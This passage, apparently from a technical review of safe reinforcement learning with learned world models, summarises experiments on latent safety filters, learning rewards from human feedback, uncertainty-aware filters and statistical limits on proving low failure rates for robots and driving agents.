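The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Spilling even one sweet counted as a failure, which would be very hard to define with coordinates. The robot's policy imitated people who had lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so it had learned a grasp that spills sweets from an open bag. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15. Three of those four runs spilled a single sweet, and the other spilled 24% of the bag.

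A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the filter probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer.

### Who supplied the labels

In both simulations, the failure labels came from the simulator's record of object positions, so they took no human time. The car's world model and classifier used 2,000 recordings of up to 100 steps. At the 1.66 seconds per label that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured in Car Racing, a person would need up to 92 hours to label every step. The F1 score of 0.984 therefore measures how well the filter works with plentiful correct labels, not with a limited number of queries.

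The Skittles test is closer to the problem of costly queries. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the visible failures in 1,300 recordings by hand. A spill is permanent, so a person can mark the moment it happens and treat every later image as a failure. Leaving the road is harder to label because the car can return. The researchers suggest that a vision-language model could do the labelling, but the labels would then depend on whether that model shares the person's idea of failure.

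The recordings also included 150 deliberate spills. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data needs some failures. Causing failures deliberately is acceptable when the result is sweets spilled on a table, but not when it is a fall from a cliff.

Even with good labels, the latent state may lack the information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) emphasises that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. This is a concern for the Car Racing models, whose autoencoder may not preserve a small pothole. The paper compares three remedies: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the safety labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The first cannot recover details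 that the encoder has discarded. The other two can preserve such details, but only for labelled dangers.

Researchers have also tested safety filters on robots other than arms. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk around a bin. The filter used a camera, a laser scanner or both, and ran on a separate computer.

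### Naming a new danger with a picture

A standard latent safety filter has to be retrained whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this step by letting the user give the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid. For example, a user who does not want a robot to sweep objects into a corner of a table provides a photograph of objects in that corner.

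AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a similarity measure. A small network, the *projector*, converts the current latent state and the user's picture into two vectors. The margin is the negative of their cosine similarity, so it falls as the scene resembles the picture more. During training, random images from the recordings are each treated as a possible failure. The safety value and fallback policy both take the chosen image as input, so they learn to avoid whichever outcome it shows.

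The user must still decide how similar is too similar. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold by applying *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to pairs of images already labelled as the same kind of failure. For the real robot, they chose a threshold that should recognise at least 90% of such pairs. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but they apply the same threshold to the safety value, assuming its errors are small.

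In the simulated car task, AnySafe had an F1 score of 0.971 across 50 different pictures, compared with 0.980 for a latent filter with one fixed obstacle. But AnySafe made dangerous errors twice as often, wrongly accepting 8.2% of the doomed states compared with the fixed filter's 4.1%. The similarity measure seems to cause the extra errors, rather than the ability to adapt, because a fixed filter that used similarity wrongly accepted 8.0%. Without the projector, the figure rose to 48%, so the world model's raw latent states are a poor guide to what a person considers similar.

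A real robot arm then swept chocolates across a table while AnySafe kept them out of the area in the user's picture. In 30 trials with different pictures, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden area in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. AnySafe also recognised an area between those covered by three fixed filters, none of which detected it.

Providing a single picture takes the user very little effort, but preparing the method requires many labels. For the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on 300 labelled recordings and set the threshold with 4,000 labelled images, using the objects' positions in each image to calculate similarity. The projector therefore learned to judge similarity by position, and a picture of a broken chocolate would probably not teach it to avoid breaking things. The method also only works for outcomes that appear in the world model's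 training images, and users can only provide pictures of dangers they know about.

### Training a policy inside a video world model

Developers can make a policy safer by training it in imagination, instead of checking its actions during deployment. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this with a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The policy has 7 billion parameters, and the video world model it trains in has 14 billion.

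For each instruction and starting image, the policy generates 16 imagined attempts in blocks of eight actions. One network scores the predicted images for task success. Another uses the current latent state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability that each action will make the robot touch an obstacle. When the developers also gave the second network the predicted images on one test task, safe success rose slightly, but the robot completed the task less often. They suspect accumulated prediction errors were the cause.

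The cost of an attempt, c, is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. The algorithm measures how far each attempt's reward and cost are from the average of the group, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

advantage = relative reward − η × relative cost

Training makes the actions in attempts with a high advantage more likely. The multiplier η works like the price λ in a constrained Markov decision process:

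η ← max(0, η + 0.05 × (average c − 0.2))

Averaging the riskiest steps is a compromise between a sum and a minimum. Hundreds of safe steps cannot lower the cost of a long collision, but a short collision can still stay within the limit of 0.2. An attempt with one step of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, and three such steps raise it to only about 0.19.

The developers tested SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. In the table, safe success means completing the task without a collision. The last column averages the paper's results for 16 individual tasks.

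| Method | Task success | Safe success | Attempts without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (OpenVLA-OFT) | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS, a filter based on explicit geometry | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeVLA, trained with a cost but no world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo had the highest safe success rate, mainly because it completed more tasks. It avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA and less often than AEGIS. It collided in more than a quarter of attempts. When obstacles were moved to positions absent from training, the safe success rate was 49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA.

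The results on real robots are better evidence of safety. In 50 trials across five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38 and touched the obstacle in three of those. WoVR, which trains in a world model without a safety cost, completed 33 and touched the obstacle in 22 of those. Each task had only ten trials per method, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The multiplier is supposed to remove the need to choose a fixed penalty, but its starting value had a large effect. On one simulated task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to recover from a poor starting value. The method's developers also acknowledge that keeping the predicted cost within the limit does not prove that the robot's actual cost will stay within it in deployment.

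SafeDojo's training caused no collisions on a real robot, but it relied on a conventional simulator. Each group of four tasks used 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions, and the simulator labelled every contact automatically. The real robot contributed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. This approach is practical where a simulator exists and the danger is as easy to define as contact. Where neither is true, a person would have to label the data, and the collisions would have to come from real recordings.

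Once training ends, the policy acts without using the world model or the contact estimates, so nothing in the method can stop a bad action. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight. A latent safety filter could do the monitoring, but if it used the same world model, it could miss the same dangers as the policy.

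## Tests of the whole procedure

Three studies have carried the procedure through to an agent acting in its environment. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with programs in place of people. Rahtz and colleagues used contractors in 2022, and in 2026 Kazantzidis and colleagues compared several ways of questioning a person. All three studies report far fewer visits to unsafe states than with ordinary trial and error, but none repeated the procedure enough times to show that its failure rate is very low.

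### ReQueST and the unseen trap

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, so human error and fatigue did not affect the results. In the navigation task, for example, a program checked whether each queried position lay inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both. They compared ReQueST with two baselines that received the same kind of labels, but for real behaviour in the training environment. One baseline acted to maximise the reward predicted by its current reward model, and the other moved at random. Every method began with a few labelled demonstrations and ran with three random seeds.

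The table gives the results for navigation, where the agent trains near the goal but starts the test with the trap in its way. The last row comes from Leike and Reddy's published charts.

| Measure | ReQueST | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as unsafe | 100% | 0% |
| Test episodes in which the agent entered the trap | 0% | 75% |
| Test episodes in which the agent reached the goal | About 60–80% | 0% |

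ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, but it failed to reach the goal in 20–40% of episodes. An agent that stood still would also have a crash rate of zero, so the crash rate has to be read together with the success rate.

The safety result covers only a narrow setting. The agent was given its coordinates and planned with hand-written dynamics, so the experiment did not test for errors in image recognition or a learned simulator. Every test episode also began in the same corner, with the trap and goal in the same places, so repeated episodes tested only one journey past one trap. The baselines had almost no chance of encountering the trap in training, and Reddy and colleagues call the baselines' failure unsurprising.

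The Car Racing test used images and a learned world model, but Reddy and colleagues measured only the total true reward. ReQueST peaked near 1,700 points, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to the baselines' repetitive queries, which rarely showed the car off the road.

That explanation suggests that ReQueST's car also drove more safely, but this can't be confirmed from the score. A car earns 1,700 points whether it reaches 170 new patches of road without touching the grass or reaches 200 and spends 300 steps on the grass, almost a third of a full episode. The study therefore has no measure of safety for an agent that learned from images.

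In both tasks, the agent did better than the demonstrator whose examples started its training. It went straight to the goal in the navigation task, while the demonstrator had wandered, and it drove faster than the slow, cautious demonstrator in Car Racing. This supports the argument that an agent with a learned reward can surpass its demonstrators, although these demonstrators had performed poorly on purpose.

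### Contractors in the 3D arena

Rahtz and colleagues collected both the recordings and the judgements from people. A single contractor drew the reward sketches in each of the two rounds. The work was monotonous, and in one round interface lag gave contractors mild motion sickness.

The main baseline was R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by acting in the arena. It received the true reward, which was 1 point for each apple and, in the cliff version, minus 1 for a fall. A second baseline moved at random, in a pattern the researchers tuned to find as many apples as possible.

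Each arena had three reward models, all trained on the same sketches, and each resulting agent ran for five sets of 100 episodes. The table summarises the results for the three sizes of the cliff version.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 on average | Very few in deployment; 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2 in training |
| R2D2 | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
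| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of the evaluation episodes |

ReQueST's training falls were all mistakes that contractors made while recording. If R2D2 always needed at least 900 falls, and this was never more than 20 times the contractors' total, the contractors must have fallen at least 45 times in each arena. Rahtz and colleagues say more careful explorers could bring the total very close to zero, but they did not test this.

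The experimenters made the comparison fair to R2D2 by choosing settings so that it would learn to eat all three apples in as few steps as possible, and by training it only until it had done so. Both choices keep its count of falls down. However, R2D2's only protection was a penalty of one point. The ratio of 3 to 20 therefore compares ReQueST with a learner that has to fall in order to learn. It does not show how ReQueST would compare with a safety filter or a human overseer who blocks dangerous moves.

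The agent received a programmed bonus for eating an apple, so the experiment does not show that sketches alone could teach the task. It provides clearer evidence about safety, because the bonus was unrelated to edges or blocks and human judgement was the agent's only source of warning about them.

The instructions may also partly explain the missing third apple. Contractors gave credit for approaching apples but none for stepping on the button that opens the gate. The planner's turn-then-walk plans also make it hard to reach the button and then go through the gate.

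In the arenas with red blocks, R2D2 barely learned the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Because the reward was already at its maximum, eating an apple barely changed it. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task. It touched blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff version, because blocks are hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

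Two differences between the agents could explain this result. R2D2 received its reward through the blocks and was not penalized for touching them. ReQueST's agent received its reward from a network that computed it from predicted images, so it gained nothing by moving a block, and people had also marked nearby blocks as bad. Running R2D2 with a direct reward and a penalty for contact would separate the two. The comparison shows the advantage of a reward signal that the agent cannot reach from inside its environment, but not that a learned reward is immune to manipulation, since the same agent sometimes collected the apple bonus without eating an apple.

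The study ran 1,500 episodes per arena, enough to measure its agents' behaviour precisely. But all the agents in an arena shared one world model and one set of sketches, so the study ran the full procedure only once per arena. The consistent results across six arenas partly make up for this.

### Real users in Car Racing

Kazantzidis and colleagues trained agents with five methods: ReQueST, DROS, DROP, DROPe and DROPJ. All five used the same world model, and a real person answered every query. The researchers also ran DRQV2, an image-based reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the oracle reward, as an upper limit on performance. DRQV2 earned about 2,800 points, but only after thousands of unsafe steps in the game. The five human-taught methods had no violations during training, not counting any in the recordings.

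Each method's best model then drove on ten random tracks. For the same answering time, the preference methods earned the highest returns, but only DROPJ clearly reduced driving off the road. The table compares DROPJ with DROPe, which lacks the safety reasons. The last column gives estimates for 1,000-step episodes, based on the scoring rule.

| Method | Mean return | Steps off the road | New patches per episode |
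|---|---|---|---|
| DROPe | 2,423 | 6.3% | About 249 |
| DROPJ | 2,097 | 0.0% | About 210 |
| DROPJ, second labeller | 2,086 | 0% | About 209 |

DROPJ's car covered about 16% less road than DROPe's. Kazantzidis and colleagues saw it slow down for bends, while the other cars took the same bends fast and briefly ran onto the grass. The researchers would choose DROP or DROPe for a real race and DROPJ for driving in a city centre.

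DROPJ's caution lowers its total score in the game. DROPe's car loses 63 points per episode for its 63 steps off the road, while DROPJ's car gives up about 390 points' worth of new road to avoid them. DROPJ is the better driver only if avoiding an off-road step is worth more than about 6 points, rather than the 1 point the game assigns. Almost anyone would value it that highly for a real car near pedestrians.

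The differences between DROPe and DROPJ in return and grass driving were both statistically significant (p = 0.006 for return), but each method's figures came from ten trials of a single model, with only the track varied. The researchers had picked each model for its high return and low grass driving, then compared the models on the same two measures, which tends to make every method look better than it is.

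A second labeller answered all the DROPJ queries again, and the car again stayed on the road throughout with the reward model trained on the new answers. The safe driving therefore did not depend on one person's answers or one training run, although both reward models relied on the same world model and the same clips.

The comparison with ReQueST needs more caution, because DROPJ's developers ran their own version of ReQueST, rewritten in a different programming framework and trained on their own recordings. They also replaced the original gradient-based planner with one that generated 15 action sequences and picked the best. After a short search, they set the planning horizon to 25 steps for ReQueST and DROS and 15 for the preference methods, instead of the original 50. In every case, the car replanned after four steps.

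Using one type of planner for all methods makes the comparison more even, but the results rank the methods only within this setup. They do not show how ReQueST would have performed with its original planner. The 1,700 points from 2019 do not show this either, because they came from a simulated user and a different world model.

### Several dangers at once

Obstacle Car Racing is the harder test of DROPJ, and its results are less clear-cut. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the share of potholes the car drove over and the share of other cars it hit, out of those it passed. They collected 1,000 answers for the version with potholes and 1,500 for the version that also has cars. At the basic game's answering rate, 1,500 answers would take about 3.3 hours.

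With potholes alone, the car hit fewer potholes, drove less on the grass and earned a higher return under the recommended weights, which give safety reasons full weight and other reasons 0.75, than when all reasons had full weight. Safer driving was also faster here because potholes slow the car down. The same model also drove well on roads without potholes, though it went onto the grass a few times, which the researchers attribute to the world model's poor rendering of kerbs.

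Once other cars were on the road, returns fell slightly below 2,000 and no choice of weights eliminated all three dangers. Lowering the weight for grass to 0.98 came closest. The agent then hit no cars and very few potholes, but it avoided them by driving on the grass more often. That might be the right priority for a real vehicle, provided that nobody is standing on the grass.

These tests compared versions of DROPJ only with one another. Without results for an agent that knows the true reward, it is hard to tell whether the remaining collisions came from the human answers, errors in the world model or the difficulty of the task.

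### How much a clean record proves

An agent that never fails in a short test may still fail fairly often. Suppose it has a probability p of entering an unsafe state in any one episode. If episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For ten episodes the exact bound is 26%, so an agent with no failures in ten episodes could still have a failure rate that high.

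| Clean episodes in a row | Failure rates up to this remain possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

DROPJ's ten clean tracks belong in the second row. Its 10,000 steps can't justify a lower limit of 0.03% per step, because the steps are not independent. A car in the middle of a straight road will almost certainly still be on the road one step later, so thousands of such steps give little evidence about whether it will stay on the road at the next sharp bend.

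The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the agent before the test. A model that leaves the road in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of staying on the road for ten episodes. If a team tests five such models, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so. Kazantzidis and colleagues evaluated models trained on different numbers of answers and with 16 combinations of weights, so they would need to test their best model on new tracks to get a trustworthy limit.

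Small tests can also fail to detect large differences between methods. If one agent fails in none of ten episodes and another fails in four, a standard exact test gives p = 0.09. The second agent would have to fail in at least five for the difference to be significant. DROS and ReQueST show no significant difference in driving on grass, but ten trials each are too few to conclude that they are equally safe.

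Each episode counts as a repetition when testing the safety of one finished agent, but testing the reliability of the method that produced it requires repeating the complete run, with new recordings, new answers and new training. Counted as complete runs, the three seeds in ReQueST's navigation task leave open the possibility that 63% of runs would produce an unsafe agent, and even those three runs shared the same hand-coded dynamics.

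Longer tests in the real environment would narrow these limits but could cause more accidents. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without an accident, and an agent whose true rate is 1% would have about three accidents over that many episodes. This may be acceptable for a robot that spills sweets, but where a single accident is intolerable, developers need evidence of safety before the agent first acts.

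### What 200 labels can certify

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, look for such evidence in the recordings. Their method needs two kinds of judgement: which of two short clips is safer, and, for 200 recorded episodes, whether the total cost exceeded a set budget. It then works as follows:

1. A network learns from the comparisons to give each state a safety score, and each recording receives the average score of its states.
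2. The program takes the top-scoring 15% of recordings and looks up which of the 200 labelled episodes, chosen at random from all recordings, fall into this group.
3. If surprisingly few of them are unsafe, the program certifies that at most a quarter of the group is unsafe.
4. It then repeats the test on larger and larger groups, and stops at the first one that fails.
5. A policy learns to imitate the recordings in the last certified group.

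About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall into the top 15%. If a quarter of that group were unsafe, we would expect 7 or 8 unsafe episodes among the 30, and four or fewer would turn up only 9.8% of the time. The test allows a 10% risk of error, so "surprisingly few" means four or fewer, and the program issues a certificate only in that case. If the first group fails, the program issues no certificate and trains the policy on a cautious selection that it reports as uncertified.

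By the same arithmetic, 200 labels cannot support a much stronger guarantee. Even 30 safe episodes out of 30 would not be enough to certify that at most 5% of the group is unsafe, because a group that is 5% unsafe produces that result 21% of the time. Haroon and Fleming found that a 5% limit led to no certificates on any task, and a 10% limit to almost none.

With the limit set at a quarter, the method certified a selection on four of 15 simulated robot tasks. In repeated draws of the labelled sample, it wrongly certified a selection at most 7.8% of the time, below the guaranteed maximum of 10%. The policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including tasks where the method certified no selection. Imitating only recordings known to be within budget matched this result but requires a label for every recording.

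The certificate applies to the training data, not to the policy. On a task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even when every training recording was within budget, the resulting policies exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks, partly because they imitated the recordings imperfectly.

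Clean data still helps a stronger algorithm. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on certified selections from the four tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. The same algorithm had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two of those tasks when it learned from the full data with a cost for every step.

Another test checked the finished policies directly by recording whether each deployed episode went over budget. Pooling the results from the 15 tasks gave an upper limit of 22.4% on the chance of an over-budget episode, compared with 62.7% for a policy that imitated all the recordings. This test measures behaviour, but it requires running the policy.

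These tests differ from the problem of unknown unsafe states in several ways. The benchmark's own cost function supplied every comparison and label, so they contained no human errors. An episode counted as unsafe only if its cost exceeded 20 or 25, so a "safe" episode could include many unsafe steps. The method also discards unsafe recordings, which a world model may need.

With ReQueST or DROPJ, a person could instead judge 200 episodes of the finished agent simulated in the world model before it acts in the real environment. If the person found no failures, the agent's failure rate in the world model would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence. This limit would hold in the real environment only if the world model stayed accurate for whole episodes, and the 3D models of Rahtz and colleagues did not.

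## Dangers that the data or the human misses

In ReQueST and DROPJ, people judge what a world model shows them, and the recordings determine what it can show. If a danger appears in none of the recordings, either method can miss it at every stage, even if people answer every query correctly.

### How a danger drops out of the procedure

Suppose the recordings of a driving task contain no ice. In the world model, a car that brakes on an icy bend slows down as it would on a dry road, because the data contain only dry-road braking. The person sees a simulated clip of the car taking the bend safely and labels it good, and the reward model learns that label correctly. In deployment, the planner simulates the same manoeuvre, predicts the same safe outcome and sends the real car off the road. Further queries would not help, since the person would be judging simulations with the same error.

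Kazantzidis and colleagues expect the safe behaviour that DROPJ learns to carry over to unforeseen situations. This is plausible for a new bend beside familiar grass, but it does not help on ice, where the reward model scores a predicted future that will not happen.

In an experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the world model's training data did not cover driving into the rectangle. When the model simulated that manoeuvre, the imagined car entered the rectangle and then jumped to a safe position outside it. A safety filter that learns from such simulations will rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

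A world model can predict a false future that looks ordinary. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. When they started it in unfamiliar states, its predictions drifted back towards latent states that were common in training. By contrast, a model that used joint positions and speeds became visibly unstable.

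On four simulated movement tasks, Berger and colleagues measured a growing gap between predicted and true body positions over 50 imagined steps. Disagreement among an ensemble of five networks should warn of such errors, but the measured disagreement started high and soon fell to the level found in familiar states. On two-dimensional maps of the latent states, the imagined states drifted toward familiar ones, which the researchers call an observation, not a definitive finding. The model also predicted too much reward, probably because a trained agent's familiar states are mostly good ones.

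### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues respond with UNISafe, which extends the latent safety filter so that the robot also avoids steps its world model cannot predict reliably. Several small networks learn from the recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, each outputting a bell curve. Their predictions tend to be similar where the recordings are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. The test for reliability has to cover the step and not just its result, because the result may look familiar, as it did when the car jumped out of the rectangle.

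The uncertainty of a step is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two networks predict the same bell curve, u is 0, however wide the curve. If they predict curves of equal width that do not overlap, u is ln 2, or about 0.69. A ball that bounces unpredictably therefore does not count as unfamiliar, provided the networks agree about the odds.

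UNISafe counts a step as unfamiliar when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold ε, which is set by conformal prediction on recordings held back from training. With 99 recordings, for example, it finds the score that 90% of the steps in each recording do not exceed, then takes the 95th smallest of these 99 values as ε. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recordings, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 90% of its steps score no higher than ε.

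The filter combines this with the margin ℓ(z) from its failure classifier:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.9, the second term is −0.4, so the step counts as a failure even if the classifier gives the predicted state a margin of +0.8. The reachability calculation then carries this failure backwards, and the robot turns away before it reaches the unfamiliar region. Because the calculation keeps the worst moment of a trajectory, one uncertain step can be enough. This gives some protection against the falling disagreement that Berger and colleagues found, as long as the first steps exceed the threshold.

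The conformal guarantee only limits false alarms on familiar steps. It does not bound how many dangerous steps will exceed ε, so even an infinitely high threshold, which would detect none of them, would satisfy it.

In a test with a simulated car, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 recordings that never entered the unsafe region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states, even though the guarantee about familiar steps held by a wider margin.

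In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
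| UNISafe with simple ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter but intervened about five times as often. The version with simple variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues credit UNISafe with the lowest failure rate, but it left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Because the training data for this task included failures, the result mostly concerns poor predictions about a known danger and is weaker evidence about entirely new dangers.

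The same team then had a real robot arm play Jenga. Their data consisted of 720 recordings, including 90 failures, and lacked most of the ways the tower could fall. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter.

Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe rules out failures. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing disturbs it or its view. They also warn that a world model can be wrong even about a step that counts as familiar.

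### When uncertainty is a poor guide to danger

UNISafe works to the extent that unfamiliar steps are the dangerous ones. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a task where they were not. A simulated robot crosses a square of 10 by 10 metres with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it senses by laser range finder. Its planner compares 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

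cost = predicted distance to the goal + λ × risk

apart from a small charge for effort. Wang kept the planner and the world model the same and changed only the measure of risk. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
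| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty was associated with more collisions, while all the other measures reduced them. Wang explains that a moving obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so uncertainty near such obstacles is low. It is often higher in open space, where data are sparse. The penalty can therefore push the robot from open space into predictable but narrow gaps. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative.

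The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the failure to improve. Wang reports a very small p-value, but it is for the comparison between the uncertainty penalty and the learned predictor. A simple test that treats the two groups of 200 episodes as independent gives p ≈ 0.08 for the rise.

Wang's setup also differs from UNISafe's in two ways. Obstacles are a known danger, but Wang's planner had only uncertainty to detect them by, whereas UNISafe keeps a separate classifier for known failures and adds uncertainty to it. Wang's planner can also trade the uncertainty penalty against progress towards the goal, while UNISafe treats every step above its threshold as a failure. Wang did not test the penalties on camera images, and notes that uncertainty behaves more sensibly when the robot can observe everything relevant and the dynamics are smooth. Together, the two studies suggest that uncertainty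 can supplement a measure of danger but cannot replace one.

Wang recommends checking any warning signal against labelled outcomes before using it. One way is to measure the probability that a randomly chosen collision state scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. This was 0.97 for the learned predictor and 0.60 for uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The advice is sensible for known dangers, but the check is impossible for a danger that has no labelled examples.

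### Learning from errors as they happen

An ensemble's models can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Each state and action looked normal on its own, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low inside the zone, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

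Their own filter relies on observed mistakes. At each step, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. Recent errors determine a radius q around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius:

cautious value = min V(z) over all z within distance q of the prediction

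If the predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary latent filter. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The rule for q is *adaptive conformal inference*. The designer picks a target for how often the error may exceed the radius, such as 20% of steps. After each step, the algorithm updates a working rate:

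new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The designer also sets an upper limit on q, because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, assuming that the run resembles the calibration data. With the settings they used on a real robot, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of the steps in a 100-step run. This bound is loose, and it doesn't limit the failure rate.

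The experiments are more persuasive. In a simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the learned world model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter failed least often of the methods compared. When the researchers changed the model's time step or fed it delayed images, UNISafe failed least often, but the new filter completed the most attempts because UNISafe treated so many states as unfamiliar that it often stalled.

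The researchers tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying sequences that had missed. When the images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best competing filter.

The filter reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. The first error on a slippery floor may leave time to brake, but there is no time if the floor suddenly gives way. The safety value V also comes from labelled failures, so the search for the worst nearby state can find only kinds of failure that V already represents, such as the collision that the new slippery zone led to.

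### The price of a blurred latent state

A more cautious filter refuses more actions, and how many of those are safe depends partly on the latent state. If the encoder maps a safe scene and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the filter must accept both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* introduces a measure of this problem called *overlap*. The paper groups recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

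Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safe steps lie in mixed cells, which also contain recorded unsafe steps, so the overlap is 30%. To refuse every recorded unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse these 300 safe steps, but it need not refuse any other safe steps. A trained classifier can distinguish steps within a cell, so it may refuse fewer.

The test was a simulated maze in which a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position appeared only in the camera image. The paper compares three existing filter designs, which differ in what the safety labels train. Each filter was set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The last column counts episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal.

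| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The world model as well | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

On average, the filter in the first row stays within its 2% limit on missed dangers, but it lets through 15% of the actions that are unsafe because of the block. Its latent state retains no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one. A filter can therefore meet an overall limit on missed dangers while being almost unable to detect one kind of danger, especially a rare one.

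With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two designs. The evidence comes from one maze and one world model. The simulator labelled 96,000 training steps automatically, which would take a person about 44 hours at the 1.66 seconds per label measured in Car Racing.

### Making unsafe examples from a written rule

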